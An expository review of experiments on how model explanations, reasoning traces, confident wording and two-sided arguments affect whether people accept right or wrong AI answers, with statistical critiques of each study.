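People read far more when the evidence is easier to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a model's verdict and two documents that opened in the same window. Participants could use the verdict or do more research, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

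With the evidence this close, explanations made no significant difference to reliance. Participants used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they came with an ordinary explanation and 35.5% when they came with none. For right verdicts, the figures were 76.1% and 72.8%. A third group, which read explanations of why the model was uncertain, used 32.1% of the wrong verdicts and 71.4% of the right ones. Use of both right and wrong verdicts was three to four percentage points higher with ordinary explanations than with none. This is the same direction as in the other experiments, but the study was too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

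Two features of the task may also have made people more careful. They could choose "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer, as participants in Kim and colleagues' study had to. And the instructions described the documents as reasonably reliable, which a user can't assume about web search results.

People read less when they were shown an explanation. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Some people seem to have treated the explanation as a summary and skipped some of the documents. That saves time when the summary is accurate, but it makes an inaccurate one harder to catch.

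### Why a contradiction is a warning

When two statements contradict each other, a reader can tell that at least one is false without knowing anything about the subject. One of Kim and colleagues' questions was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's wrong response began with "yes" but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. By those figures, about half of South Americans live in Brazil, which contradicts the answer.

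An explanation is more likely to contradict itself when the answer is wrong, because the model may still recall true facts about the subject that conflict with the answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did.

Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations, and about 73% of those with no explanation. A contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect but lowered acceptance little further, and most participants either missed it or ignored it. However, the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so the contradictory and consistent explanations belonged to different questions, and the three questions with contradictory explanations may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

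Si and colleagues found further signs that readers use contradictions to spot wrong explanations. When workers correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often (40.7% of the time) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One worker noted that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

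Showing two explanations, one for each side, can give the same kind of warning. When asked to argue for the wrong side, ChatGPT sometimes conceded the point. For example, while defending the false claim that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars, it acknowledged that there was more than one sled. Workers shown both explanations mentioned that the two sides pointed to the same answer in 26.9% of the reasons they gave for their decisions.

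The lack of a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and, as in Kim and colleagues' materials, a quarter of the wrong ones come with contradictory explanations. Rejecting those would only reduce the share of wrong answers from 50% to 43%.

Readers also get no warning if the model changes its facts to fit its answer. When Cox and colleagues pushed a model towards a wrong answer about Lionel Messi, it wrote that he plays basketball. That explanation is false but consistent with the answer, so only a reader who knows about Messi or looks him up can catch the error.

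### Length, confidence and timing

Readers also respond to features of an explanation that have little to do with its content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model had answered exam questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA.

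In one part of the study, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

Long explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their ratings (0.5 is chance) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons, a difference small enough to be noise. Both figures are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had the models express high, medium or low confidence regardless of their actual confidence. With the models' usual explanations, participants scored about 0.6. The models' token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78,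 so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence. They kept only the responses where it did, such as those that contained "I am not sure" when the model had assigned its answer a low probability. For these responses, participants' ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

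But participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Across the study, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reader who knows that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. Knowing that it's doubtful would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up, which participants couldn't do.

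Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, also studied expressions of confidence, this time at the end of a step-by-step rationale laid out like a chain of thought. Their 68 participants each saw six answers to factual questions. Each answer came with a rationale that was either correct or contained a deliberate error, and that ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. One group saw the rationale immediately, another after a short delay, and a third only after pressing a button.

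Participants said they would accept 96% of the answers when the rationale expressed certainty, 91% when it expressed neither certainty nor doubt, and 84% when it expressed doubt. They accepted 94% of answers with correct rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. Timing made no significant difference.

The study is small for a design with so many conditions. Each kind of rationale was shown in 204 decisions, so the eight-point difference between correct and flawed ones is about 16 decisions. The timing groups had only 22 or 23 people each. Sun and colleagues calculated that 48 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but that is far too few to compare three separate groups. Warren and colleagues needed 207 for theirs. The study could therefore easily have missed a medium-sized effect of timing.

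We also learn little about overreliance from the flawed rationales. In Sun and colleagues' example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer is correctly "no" in both versions. The flawed rationale places Miami in California before concluding that it isn't on the West Coast. Participants are right to accept this answer, and those who reject it because of the bad reasoning are rejecting a true answer.

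## Judging an answer from the model's reasoning trace

In most of these experiments, the explanation was a short, tidy text that supported the answer. A raw reasoning trace is usually longer and messier, with false starts, doubts and repeated checks. These could help a reader recognise a wrong answer. But a long trace could also make any answer more convincing, because it looks like the result of hard work.

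*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, whose raw traces are public, answered the problems. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer without one, so they chose high school graduates who had studied these subjects but could rarely solve problems this hard.

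Five groups of about 25 people saw different displays. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's raw trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots show. A fourth saw a post-hoc explanation that argued for the answer, and a fifth saw two arguments, one for the answer and one against. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement, so accepting every answer would have earned only half the possible bonus.

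| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, measures discrimination. In Palod and colleagues' data, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Yet they conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because both increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

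### Trust and discrimination

The index d′ (pronounced "d prime") separates how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones from how willing they are to accept answers in general. It is

d′ = z(*R*) − z(*W*),

where *R* is the share of right answers accepted and *W* the share of wrong answers accepted. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the raw trace, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.54) is 0.10, so d′ is 0.57. For the answer alone, it is 0.26 − 0.10, or 0.16, and for the arguments for and against it is 0.46 + 0.08, or 0.54.

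The formula is based on the idea that each answer seems more or less plausible to the reader, who accepts those above some cut-off. Right answers seem more plausible than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. A more trusting reader has a lower cut-off and accepts more answers of both kinds, but d′ stays the same. A reader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0.

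Readers who saw the trace accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made them more trusting, d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, would have stayed at 0.16, and they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers.

The claim that traces persuade is still partly true. Readers who saw the trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% for those who saw only the answer. If the trace had only helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, they would have accepted fewer wrong answers. It seems to have also made them more trusting, and the two effects cancelled out for wrong answers.

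Readers were still far from reliable with the trace. They judged 60.5% of the answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Their d′ of 0.57 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, slightly above the 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues found for ordinary explanations of exam and trivia answers.

These estimates are imprecise because each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements. The 14.6-point rise for right answers has a margin of error of about 13 points. For wrong answers, the margin is about 14 points, so the trace could have made readers noticeably better or worse at rejecting them. The 0.41 difference in d′ between the trace and the answer alone has a margin of about 0.5. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and half of them were about the same four problems. A study would need at least 75 people per group to detect a difference this large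 reliably.

### The researchers' own reading

Palod and colleagues put more weight on what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with arguments for and against. These results contradict the paper's introduction, where they write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

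They attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without a trace. But participants in the other groups knew just as little, so if they judged better with a trace, the trace gave them useful information.

The researchers also say the arguments for and against were the only display that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. The summary did both too, but by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

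In the study's main statistical model, which allows for differences between people and problems, readers were significantly less accurate with the answer alone than with arguments for and against, with 28% lower odds of a correct judgement. But in the same model, readers did practically as well with the trace as with the arguments for and against (odds ratio 1.01). The result is therefore nearly as good evidence for showing the trace as for showing both sides.

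The evidence is weak in both cases. In a simpler comparison in the paper, the advantage of showing both sides over showing the answer alone was 7.3 points (95% interval −2.6 to 17.0). The statistical model's interval is narrower than the raw counts would give, although accounting for differences between people should normally widen it.

Palod and colleagues have better evidence for their warning that a trace doesn't protect readers from wrong answers. People who had a financial reason to catch wrong answers still missed more than half of them.

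### When a trace doesn't help

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for raw traces, even though the one-sided explanations played no part in producing the answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) similarly reports that participants rated R1's raw traces as less interpretable on every dimension than summaries, post-hoc explanations or traces built to be verifiably correct.

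These ratings are a poor guide to how useful a trace is for catching errors. Working back from Palod and colleagues' percentages gives the following counts for the group that saw raw traces:

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

Readers who found a trace helpful accepted almost every answer. Readers could tell right answers from wrong ones almost only when they didn't find the trace helpful. Perhaps traces that lead to wrong answers more often wander or contradict themselves, and readers notice this even when they can't find the mistake.

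Another possible explanation is that participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. This alone wouldn't explain why they rejected right answers so much less often than wrong ones.

One-sided explanations didn't provide the same warning. When readers found one unhelpful, they accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, though this happened only 34 times.

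Traces also seem to have helped only people who didn't already know the answer. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 61.7% with the trace. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. These groups are smaller than the full ones, so even large differences may be due to chance.

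Summaries may remove some of what makes a trace useful. In one problem, participants judged the value of an integral. R1's trace showed each line of the integration by parts and included several checks that a symmetry rule applied. The summary kept the symmetry rule but replaced the integration with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations", so readers could not check that step from the summary.

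Even the result for raw traces may not hold for simple factual questions. Someone who remembers some school mathematics can follow parts of the derivation in an exam problem's trace, but a trace about a stranger's birthplace mostly contains other claims that the reader would also have to look up.

### Arguments for and against

Only showing arguments both for and against an answer brought acceptance of wrong answers below 50%. For the integral, R1's answer was right, and the argument against it listed only mistakes that someone might have made, such as a wrong sign in the integration, and none that R1 had made. When an answer is wrong, the argument against it can be based on an actual mistake, and a careful reader can notice the difference.

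Compared with a one-sided explanation, however, showing both sides also lowered acceptance of right answers, from 74.0% to 67.7%. d′ rose only from 0.44 to 0.54, a small difference compared with the margin of error. Si and colleagues' experiment with claims based on Wikipedia had a similar result. If agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, the d′ calculated from their figures is 0.74 for a single explanation and 0.76 for explanations on both sides. In both experiments, the second argument seems to have made readers more cautious without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

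Caution is useful when a model is often wrong. In Palod and colleagues' data, adding the opposing argument lowered readers' accuracy by 6.3 points when the model's answer was right and raised it by 11.1 points when the answer was wrong. Readers therefore judge more accurately when they see both arguments if the model is right less than 64% of the time. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the threshold was 60%.

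People accepted both right and wrong answers about 7 points less often when they saw arguments for and against the answer than when they saw the raw trace. With the trace, people therefore judge more answers correctly if the model is right more than half the time, and fewer if it is right less often. The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment changed d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by less than 0.2.

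### Which flaws readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted specific errors in chains of thought and asked 800 people whether they saw one, whereas Palod and colleagues didn't ask readers what was wrong with a trace. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

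The researchers took chains that two human reviewers had checked for errors and changed them in one of three ways. They removed an important step and smoothed over the gap (omission), reversed a claim so that it conflicted with the rest (contradiction), or added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description (invented detail). The last two columns below separate cases where the verdict matched the benchmark's label ("right") from those where it didn't.

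| Planted flaw | Participants who reported an error | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Participants missed about 60% of the omissions and about a third of the other flaws. An omission is hard to notice because there is no false sentence to find. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating, in which case they weren't overlooking an error.

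Participants reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even in sound chains, but they were worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones. Their d′, which counts an error reported in a flawed chain as a hit and one reported in a sound chain as a false alarm, fell from about 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions, from 1.9 to 1.5 for contradictions and from 1.8 to 1.4 for invented details. Many participants seem to have disliked the conclusion and inferred that the reasoning must be faulty, rather than reading the chain more carefully.

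That inference isn't unreasonable, since a chain that leads to a wrong verdict may well contain a bad step that the reviewers missed. But people can make it only if they have an opinion about the verdict, as most do on a moral question. Someone who asks for the tenth king of Nepal usually has no opinion about who it was, so a wrong name won't prompt them to look for a mistake.

Invented details are also harder to catch in answers to factual questions. Park and colleagues' participants could compare each detail with the picture, but a user who reads that a list on the AAAI website names John Mylopoulos as a Fellow in 2005 has to open the website to check. Contradictions are visible to anyone who reads the whole text. A missing king is probably the hardest error to notice, because it is an omission and the reader doesn't know the fact that was left out.

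The detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the first question was whether the reasoning contained an error, and chatbot users are not prompted to look for one.

Participants who missed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7 and their trust in the system at 3.12, close to the ratings for sound reasoning chains (4.21 and 3.23). Those who reported the error gave ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. This suggests that errors reduced trust only among people who noticed them. But people who already agreed with the verdict may also have looked less carefully, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

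Park and colleagues also report that participants missed an error and still gave a high rating for agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases for omissions, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. The size of this effect is uncertain, because an appendix gives omission rates of 42% with right verdicts and 35% with wrong ones, which can't average to 27.5%. Omissions clearly have the highest rate in both sets of figures.

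### Confident wording

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone barely changed their agreement with the verdict or their trust.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But their averages seem to include the sound chains, since the average for the three kinds of flawed chain alone is 58%. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. People reported fewer errors, but they may not have become worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

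In the factual experiment by Sun and colleagues, tone also influenced how confident participants were in their own decisions. Their average confidence was 5.96 out of 7 when the rationale ended with an added sentence expressing certainty and 5.31 when it ended with one expressing doubt. Some participants said that they read the steps to find where an answer had gone wrong, and that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary. But the difference in confidence between correct and flawed rationales was less than half as large as the difference due to tone, with averages of 5.77 and 5.47.

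### Models as checkers

Models have similar difficulty with omissions. Park and colleagues asked six models to find the same planted errors, and the models caught 30–68% of the omissions, compared with 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details. Omissions were also the most common flaw the researchers found in chains that these models wrote themselves.

The model's instructions greatly affected how many omissions it found. When told only to look for factual or logical errors, it found 31% of the omissions. When given definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79%. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. When told to check specifically for a missing step, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. A list of common errors might help human readers in the same way, but the researchers didn't test this.

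A chain of thought can also influence a model that judges the final answer. Tu, Ni and Bi found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* that seeing the reasoning substantially changed how models judged factual and mathematical answers, and that weaker and stronger judges reacted differently.

### Finding the faulty step

People judge a model's answer much better when they can work out each step themselves. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 students GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or multi-step factual questions. Each solution appeared in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of sub-questions. They planted one error in some of the versions.

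Across all formats, participants noticed something wrong in 163 of 173 flawed versions (94%) and raised false alarms on 32 of 227 sound ones (14%). They were worse at identifying the error, naming the right step in 109 of the flawed versions (63%) and correctly describing the kind of error in only 43.

| Format | False alarms | Right step, when they named one | Willingness to rely on it, out of 5 |
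|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3.32 |
| Step by step | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 4.04 |
| Several chains and a vote | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 3.88 |
| Sub-questions | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 3.52 |
| Reusable template | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 3.54 |

The 94% is much higher than the rates in Park and colleagues' experiment, and the design of the study that found it probably explains much of the difference. Each participant saw the same problem six times, with an error in only some versions, so a wrong number could stand out because it disagreed with the other versions, whereas chatbot users normally see only one. For the factual questions, participants also had the source text in front of them, and the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats.

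Participants' confidence didn't match their performance. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose the plan and 15 the sub-questions. Only four chose plain step-by-step reasoning, although participants had the lowest false-alarm rate and found the faulty step most often with that format.

The differences in false alarms amount to only a few judgements and could easily be chance. The plan's poor result for finding the faulty step, 12 of 21 compared with 21 of 22, is less likely to be chance, but the formats also differed in length and wording. The reliance ratings came from a separate problem without planted errors, so they can't show whether people relied less on flawed reasoning.

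The layout of the reasoning can make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. They judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly when the reasoning was plain text, and 85.6% when a diagram linked the steps and let them move through one at a time.

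Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, and the diagram could have raised accuracy just by making students more suspicious. With the diagram, students also identified the exact faulty step more often (85.2% compared with 66.1%), which suspicion alone can't explain. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time taken, probably because of a copying error, so its significance levels are less certain than its percentages.

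Even a reader who finds a false step in a trace, such as a wrong date, may not know whether the answer depends on it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a trace influenced later ones and asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where most participants agreed, the majority choice was still right only 42% of the time.

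## Deciding after reading a model's reasoning: a hiring task and a law-school test

People often read a model's answer to help them make a decision, and they may know something relevant that the model doesn't. If its reasoning makes them trust the model more, they may give too little weight to what they know.

### A fact the model lacks

In a preregistered experiment from November 2025, 752 people played hiring managers, deciding whether to hire invented job candidates with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were paid $4 plus up to $6 for good decisions. The model's prompt included the candidate's education and experience, each scored from 1 to 5, and the scores and outcomes of ten earlier candidates.

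Participants made a first decision before they saw the model's advice and a final one afterwards. In the first phase, they had no important information that the model lacked. In the second phase, they had a decisive fact that the model didn't have, and the researchers told them so.

One group saw only the model's decision. Another also saw a short paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer text with three separate reasons. The table shows how often participants' decisions agreed with the model's and how much the private fact improved their accuracy.

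| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the private fact | Agreement with it | Accuracy gained from the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Participants who saw reasoning agreed with the model more often in both phases and benefited less from information that only they had. The researchers describe this as trust crowding out private knowledge.

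They also call the reasoning a "powerful persuasive heuristic", which is a strong description of differences this small. In the second phase, people who saw the extensive reasoning followed the model in about four more of every hundred decisions than people who saw none. Those who saw the extensive reasoning still kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of the private fact. Agreement differed by less than a percentage point between the brief and extensive versions.

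However, agreement rates can understate the reasoning's influence because they include people who would have made the same decision anyway. Suppose 80% of first decisions in the first phase already matched the model's, and none of those decisions changed. Agreement of 88.7% would then mean that people switched to the model's decision in about 44% of the remaining cases, and agreement of 90.7% that they switched in about 54%. That gap would be five times the two-point difference in the table.

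### Why the same trust helps and hurts

There are only two possible decisions about a candidate, so when a participant and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the reasoning makes participants switch to the model's side in an extra share *d* of all decisions, and the model is right in a share *r* of those. Their accuracy then changes by

*dr* − *d*(1 − *r*) = *d*(2*r* − 1).

This is positive if the model is right in more than half of the extra switches. In the first phase, participants have no special information, so a capable model may well be right more often than they are when they disagree with it. In the second phase, a participant who disagrees with the model because of a decisive fact is usually right, so switching usually replaces a correct decision with a wrong one.

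For example, suppose the model is right in 70% of the extra switches in the first phase and 20% in the second. Extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points in the first phase and 4.4 in the second, so accuracy would rise by 0.8 points in the first and fall by 2.6 in the second. The benefit of the private fact, measured as the difference in accuracy between the phases, would shrink by 3.4 points. Almost a quarter of that decrease would come from people doing better without the fact, so the smaller benefit would only partly reflect worse decisions.

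The extensive reasoning reduced disagreement with the model by nearly a fifth in both phases, from 11.3% to 9.3% of decisions in the first, without the private fact, and from 22.7% to 18.3% in the second, with it. Ideally, reasoning would make people defer more in the first phase but not in the second. People seem to have become less willing to overrule the model, whether or not they had a good reason to.

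*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports a similar habit in people who forecast demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 sales, but a shop manager knows about a promotion and expects 200. A manager who always gives the two forecasts equal weight will predict 150, which includes only half of the extra sales they expect. On a day without a promotion, the same manager might guess 120 for no particular reason and move the forecast from 100 to 110, which probably makes it worse.

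This habit increased forecasting errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%. In a third, steering people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced errors by 34%. Knowing what information a model used can therefore be useful even without an explanation of how it reached its answer. In the hiring experiment, all three groups already knew that the model lacked the decisive fact, so they had little more to learn about that from its reasoning.

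Crowding out may also happen because people count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models such decisions mathematically. In the model, the effect of advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also covers correlation neglect, or treating overlapping information as if it were independent.

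Suppose a candidate's scores make rejection three times as likely as hiring to be the right decision, and a private fact favours hiring by five to one. Together they favour hiring by five to three. But if someone treats the model's advice, which rests on the same scores, as new evidence, they count the three-to-one odds twice and end up favouring rejection by nine to five. Three paragraphs of reasons drawn from the same ten records could make this mistake easier, but the hiring experiment didn't test whether people made it.

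### Reasoning edited to support a decision

Participants in the hiring experiment read prepared versions of a model's reasoning, not the raw trace. For the extensive version, the researchers prompted a model to rewrite the full reasoning as three reasons supporting the final decision, in the first person and as if the writer were working things out in the moment. For the brief version, they asked for the shortest passage of reasoning needed to reach a clear decision, and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

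Both texts were therefore closer to a one-sided explanation than to a reasoning trace, although they were written to look like thinking. The editing removed most of the doubts and changes of direction that might have made a reader cautious.

One of the researchers' examples shows what brief reasoning can leave out. The candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief reasoning recommended rejection because an earlier candidate with the same experience and a score of 4 for education had been rejected. But the records also included someone who was hired with the same education as that earlier candidate and less experience. Two others had identical scores, and only one of them was hired. The records were much less consistent than the brief reasoning implied. The extensive version mentioned the less experienced candidate, but only to say that the new candidate didn't fit that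 profile either.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about polished reasoning than about raw traces. Waiting time may also explain a little of the extensive version's effect, because the group that saw no reasoning watched a loading animation timed to match the brief reasoning, not the extensive reasoning.

### Ten law-school problems

In *Explaining Too Much*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which people could use a model's reasoning to solve problems themselves. They gave 559 Americans ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, though the problems require no knowledge of law. In one, people choose which of five statements is most like Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

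Participants worked with a chat window beside each problem. They had to send the model at least one message per problem and could ask as many further questions as they liked before choosing their own answer. The researchers had selected the problems so that the models in the study got five of the ten right.

One group saw only the model's answer. Another watched a full reasoning trace appear and then pressed a button to see the answer. A third saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer. At the end, participants estimated how many problems they had solved and rated their trust in the AI.

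| Display | Problems solved, of 10 | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 |
| Summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 |

People who saw the full trace trusted the AI more than those who saw only the answer, but solved about 0.7 fewer problems, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had predicted that traces would improve performance.

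The full traces may not have caused the lower score, because the groups saw output from different models. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the other two groups. Each model got five problems right, but models with the same score can miss different problems. Participants will do better with a model that misses five problems most people can solve than with one that misses five most people find baffling, even if both show only their answers. Errors may also be easier to notice in one model's writing than in the other's.

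The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, because it let people form their own view before they saw the answer. That is possible, but a person who has read a long argument for an option may already be committed to it before the answer appears. The experiment can't separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button. A better test would show the same model's answers with and without its trace, and use the button in both groups or neither.

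The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner, because GPT-5 produced both and neither group had to press a button. The summary made no measurable difference to scores. The gap was 0.07 problems, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Trust was 0.22 points higher with the summary on the five-point scale, a modest but statistically significant difference.

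Even in this comparison, the groups were asked different questions. After each problem, only people who saw a summary rated how useful the reasoning was, whether it matched the answer, and how confident they were in the model's answer. Answering these questions ten times might affect how much people say they trust the AI. It probably also explains part of why the summary group took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group.

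The summary can change people's decisions without changing their score, because gains from accepting more right answers can cancel out losses from accepting more wrong ones.

### What people thought they had scored

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, but only because it solved fewer problems. Its members still rated the traces 78.6 out of 100 for usefulness, so a reader's impression that a trace helped is weak evidence that it did.

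People's estimates had almost no relation to their actual scores, with correlations of 0.10 or less in every group. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.59 (0.5 is chance).

The experiment had no group that worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether the AI caused this overconfidence. An earlier paper from some of the same researchers, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), did include such a group. In its second experiment, 452 people tried 20 LSAT problems, with or without ChatGPT. The researchers promised them a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately.

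| | Problems solved, of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the paper's second experiment, people overestimated their scores by almost four problems whether or not they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT helped its users solve more problems, and their estimates rose by about the same amount. AI users had seemed more biased in the first experiment, but its comparison group came from an earlier study by other researchers. Aalto University announced the research under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but the second experiment doesn't support that claim.

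In the newer experiment, Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake a pleasant, fluent exchange for a sign that they are doing well. Participants who saw traces or summaries found the interaction more interesting and enjoyable, and those who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate their scores more. But the researchers didn't vary enjoyment separately, and people may enjoy a task more because they believe they are doing well. The summary also didn't significantly increase overestimation compared with the answer alone, so in that group there was little extra overestimation for enjoyment to explain.

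### Thinking first

How participants described using the chat may explain more. In the full-trace group, 35% mostly took their answers from the model, and 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's. In the summary group, the shares were 28% and 29%. One person who saw summaries described checking the model's reasoning whenever its answer differed from their own, and keeping their original answer if the reasoning wasn't convincing. About a tenth of those who saw full traces found them a burden, and some asked the model for a shorter version.

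The differences between the groups could be due to chance, and the shares depend on what people chose to write. But the researchers reasonably suggest, based on these results, that a chatbot could ask users what they think while it prepares its answer. This might make people more likely to compare their own reasoning with the chatbot's instead of only reading the chatbot's.

In the hiring experiment, making a decision before seeing the advice didn't fully protect people from being swayed by the reasoning. Everyone decided first, and some still went against what they knew. Because no group skipped that step, the experiment can't show whether it reduced the effect.

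### From hiring and logic to facts

A logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, so participants in the answer-only group could correct some of the model's mistakes by thinking, which is why they solved more problems than it did. Someone who knows no Nepalese history can't correct a wrong name for the tenth king that way. That person has little knowledge of their own to rely on instead, so whether trusting the model more helps them depends mainly on how often it is right.

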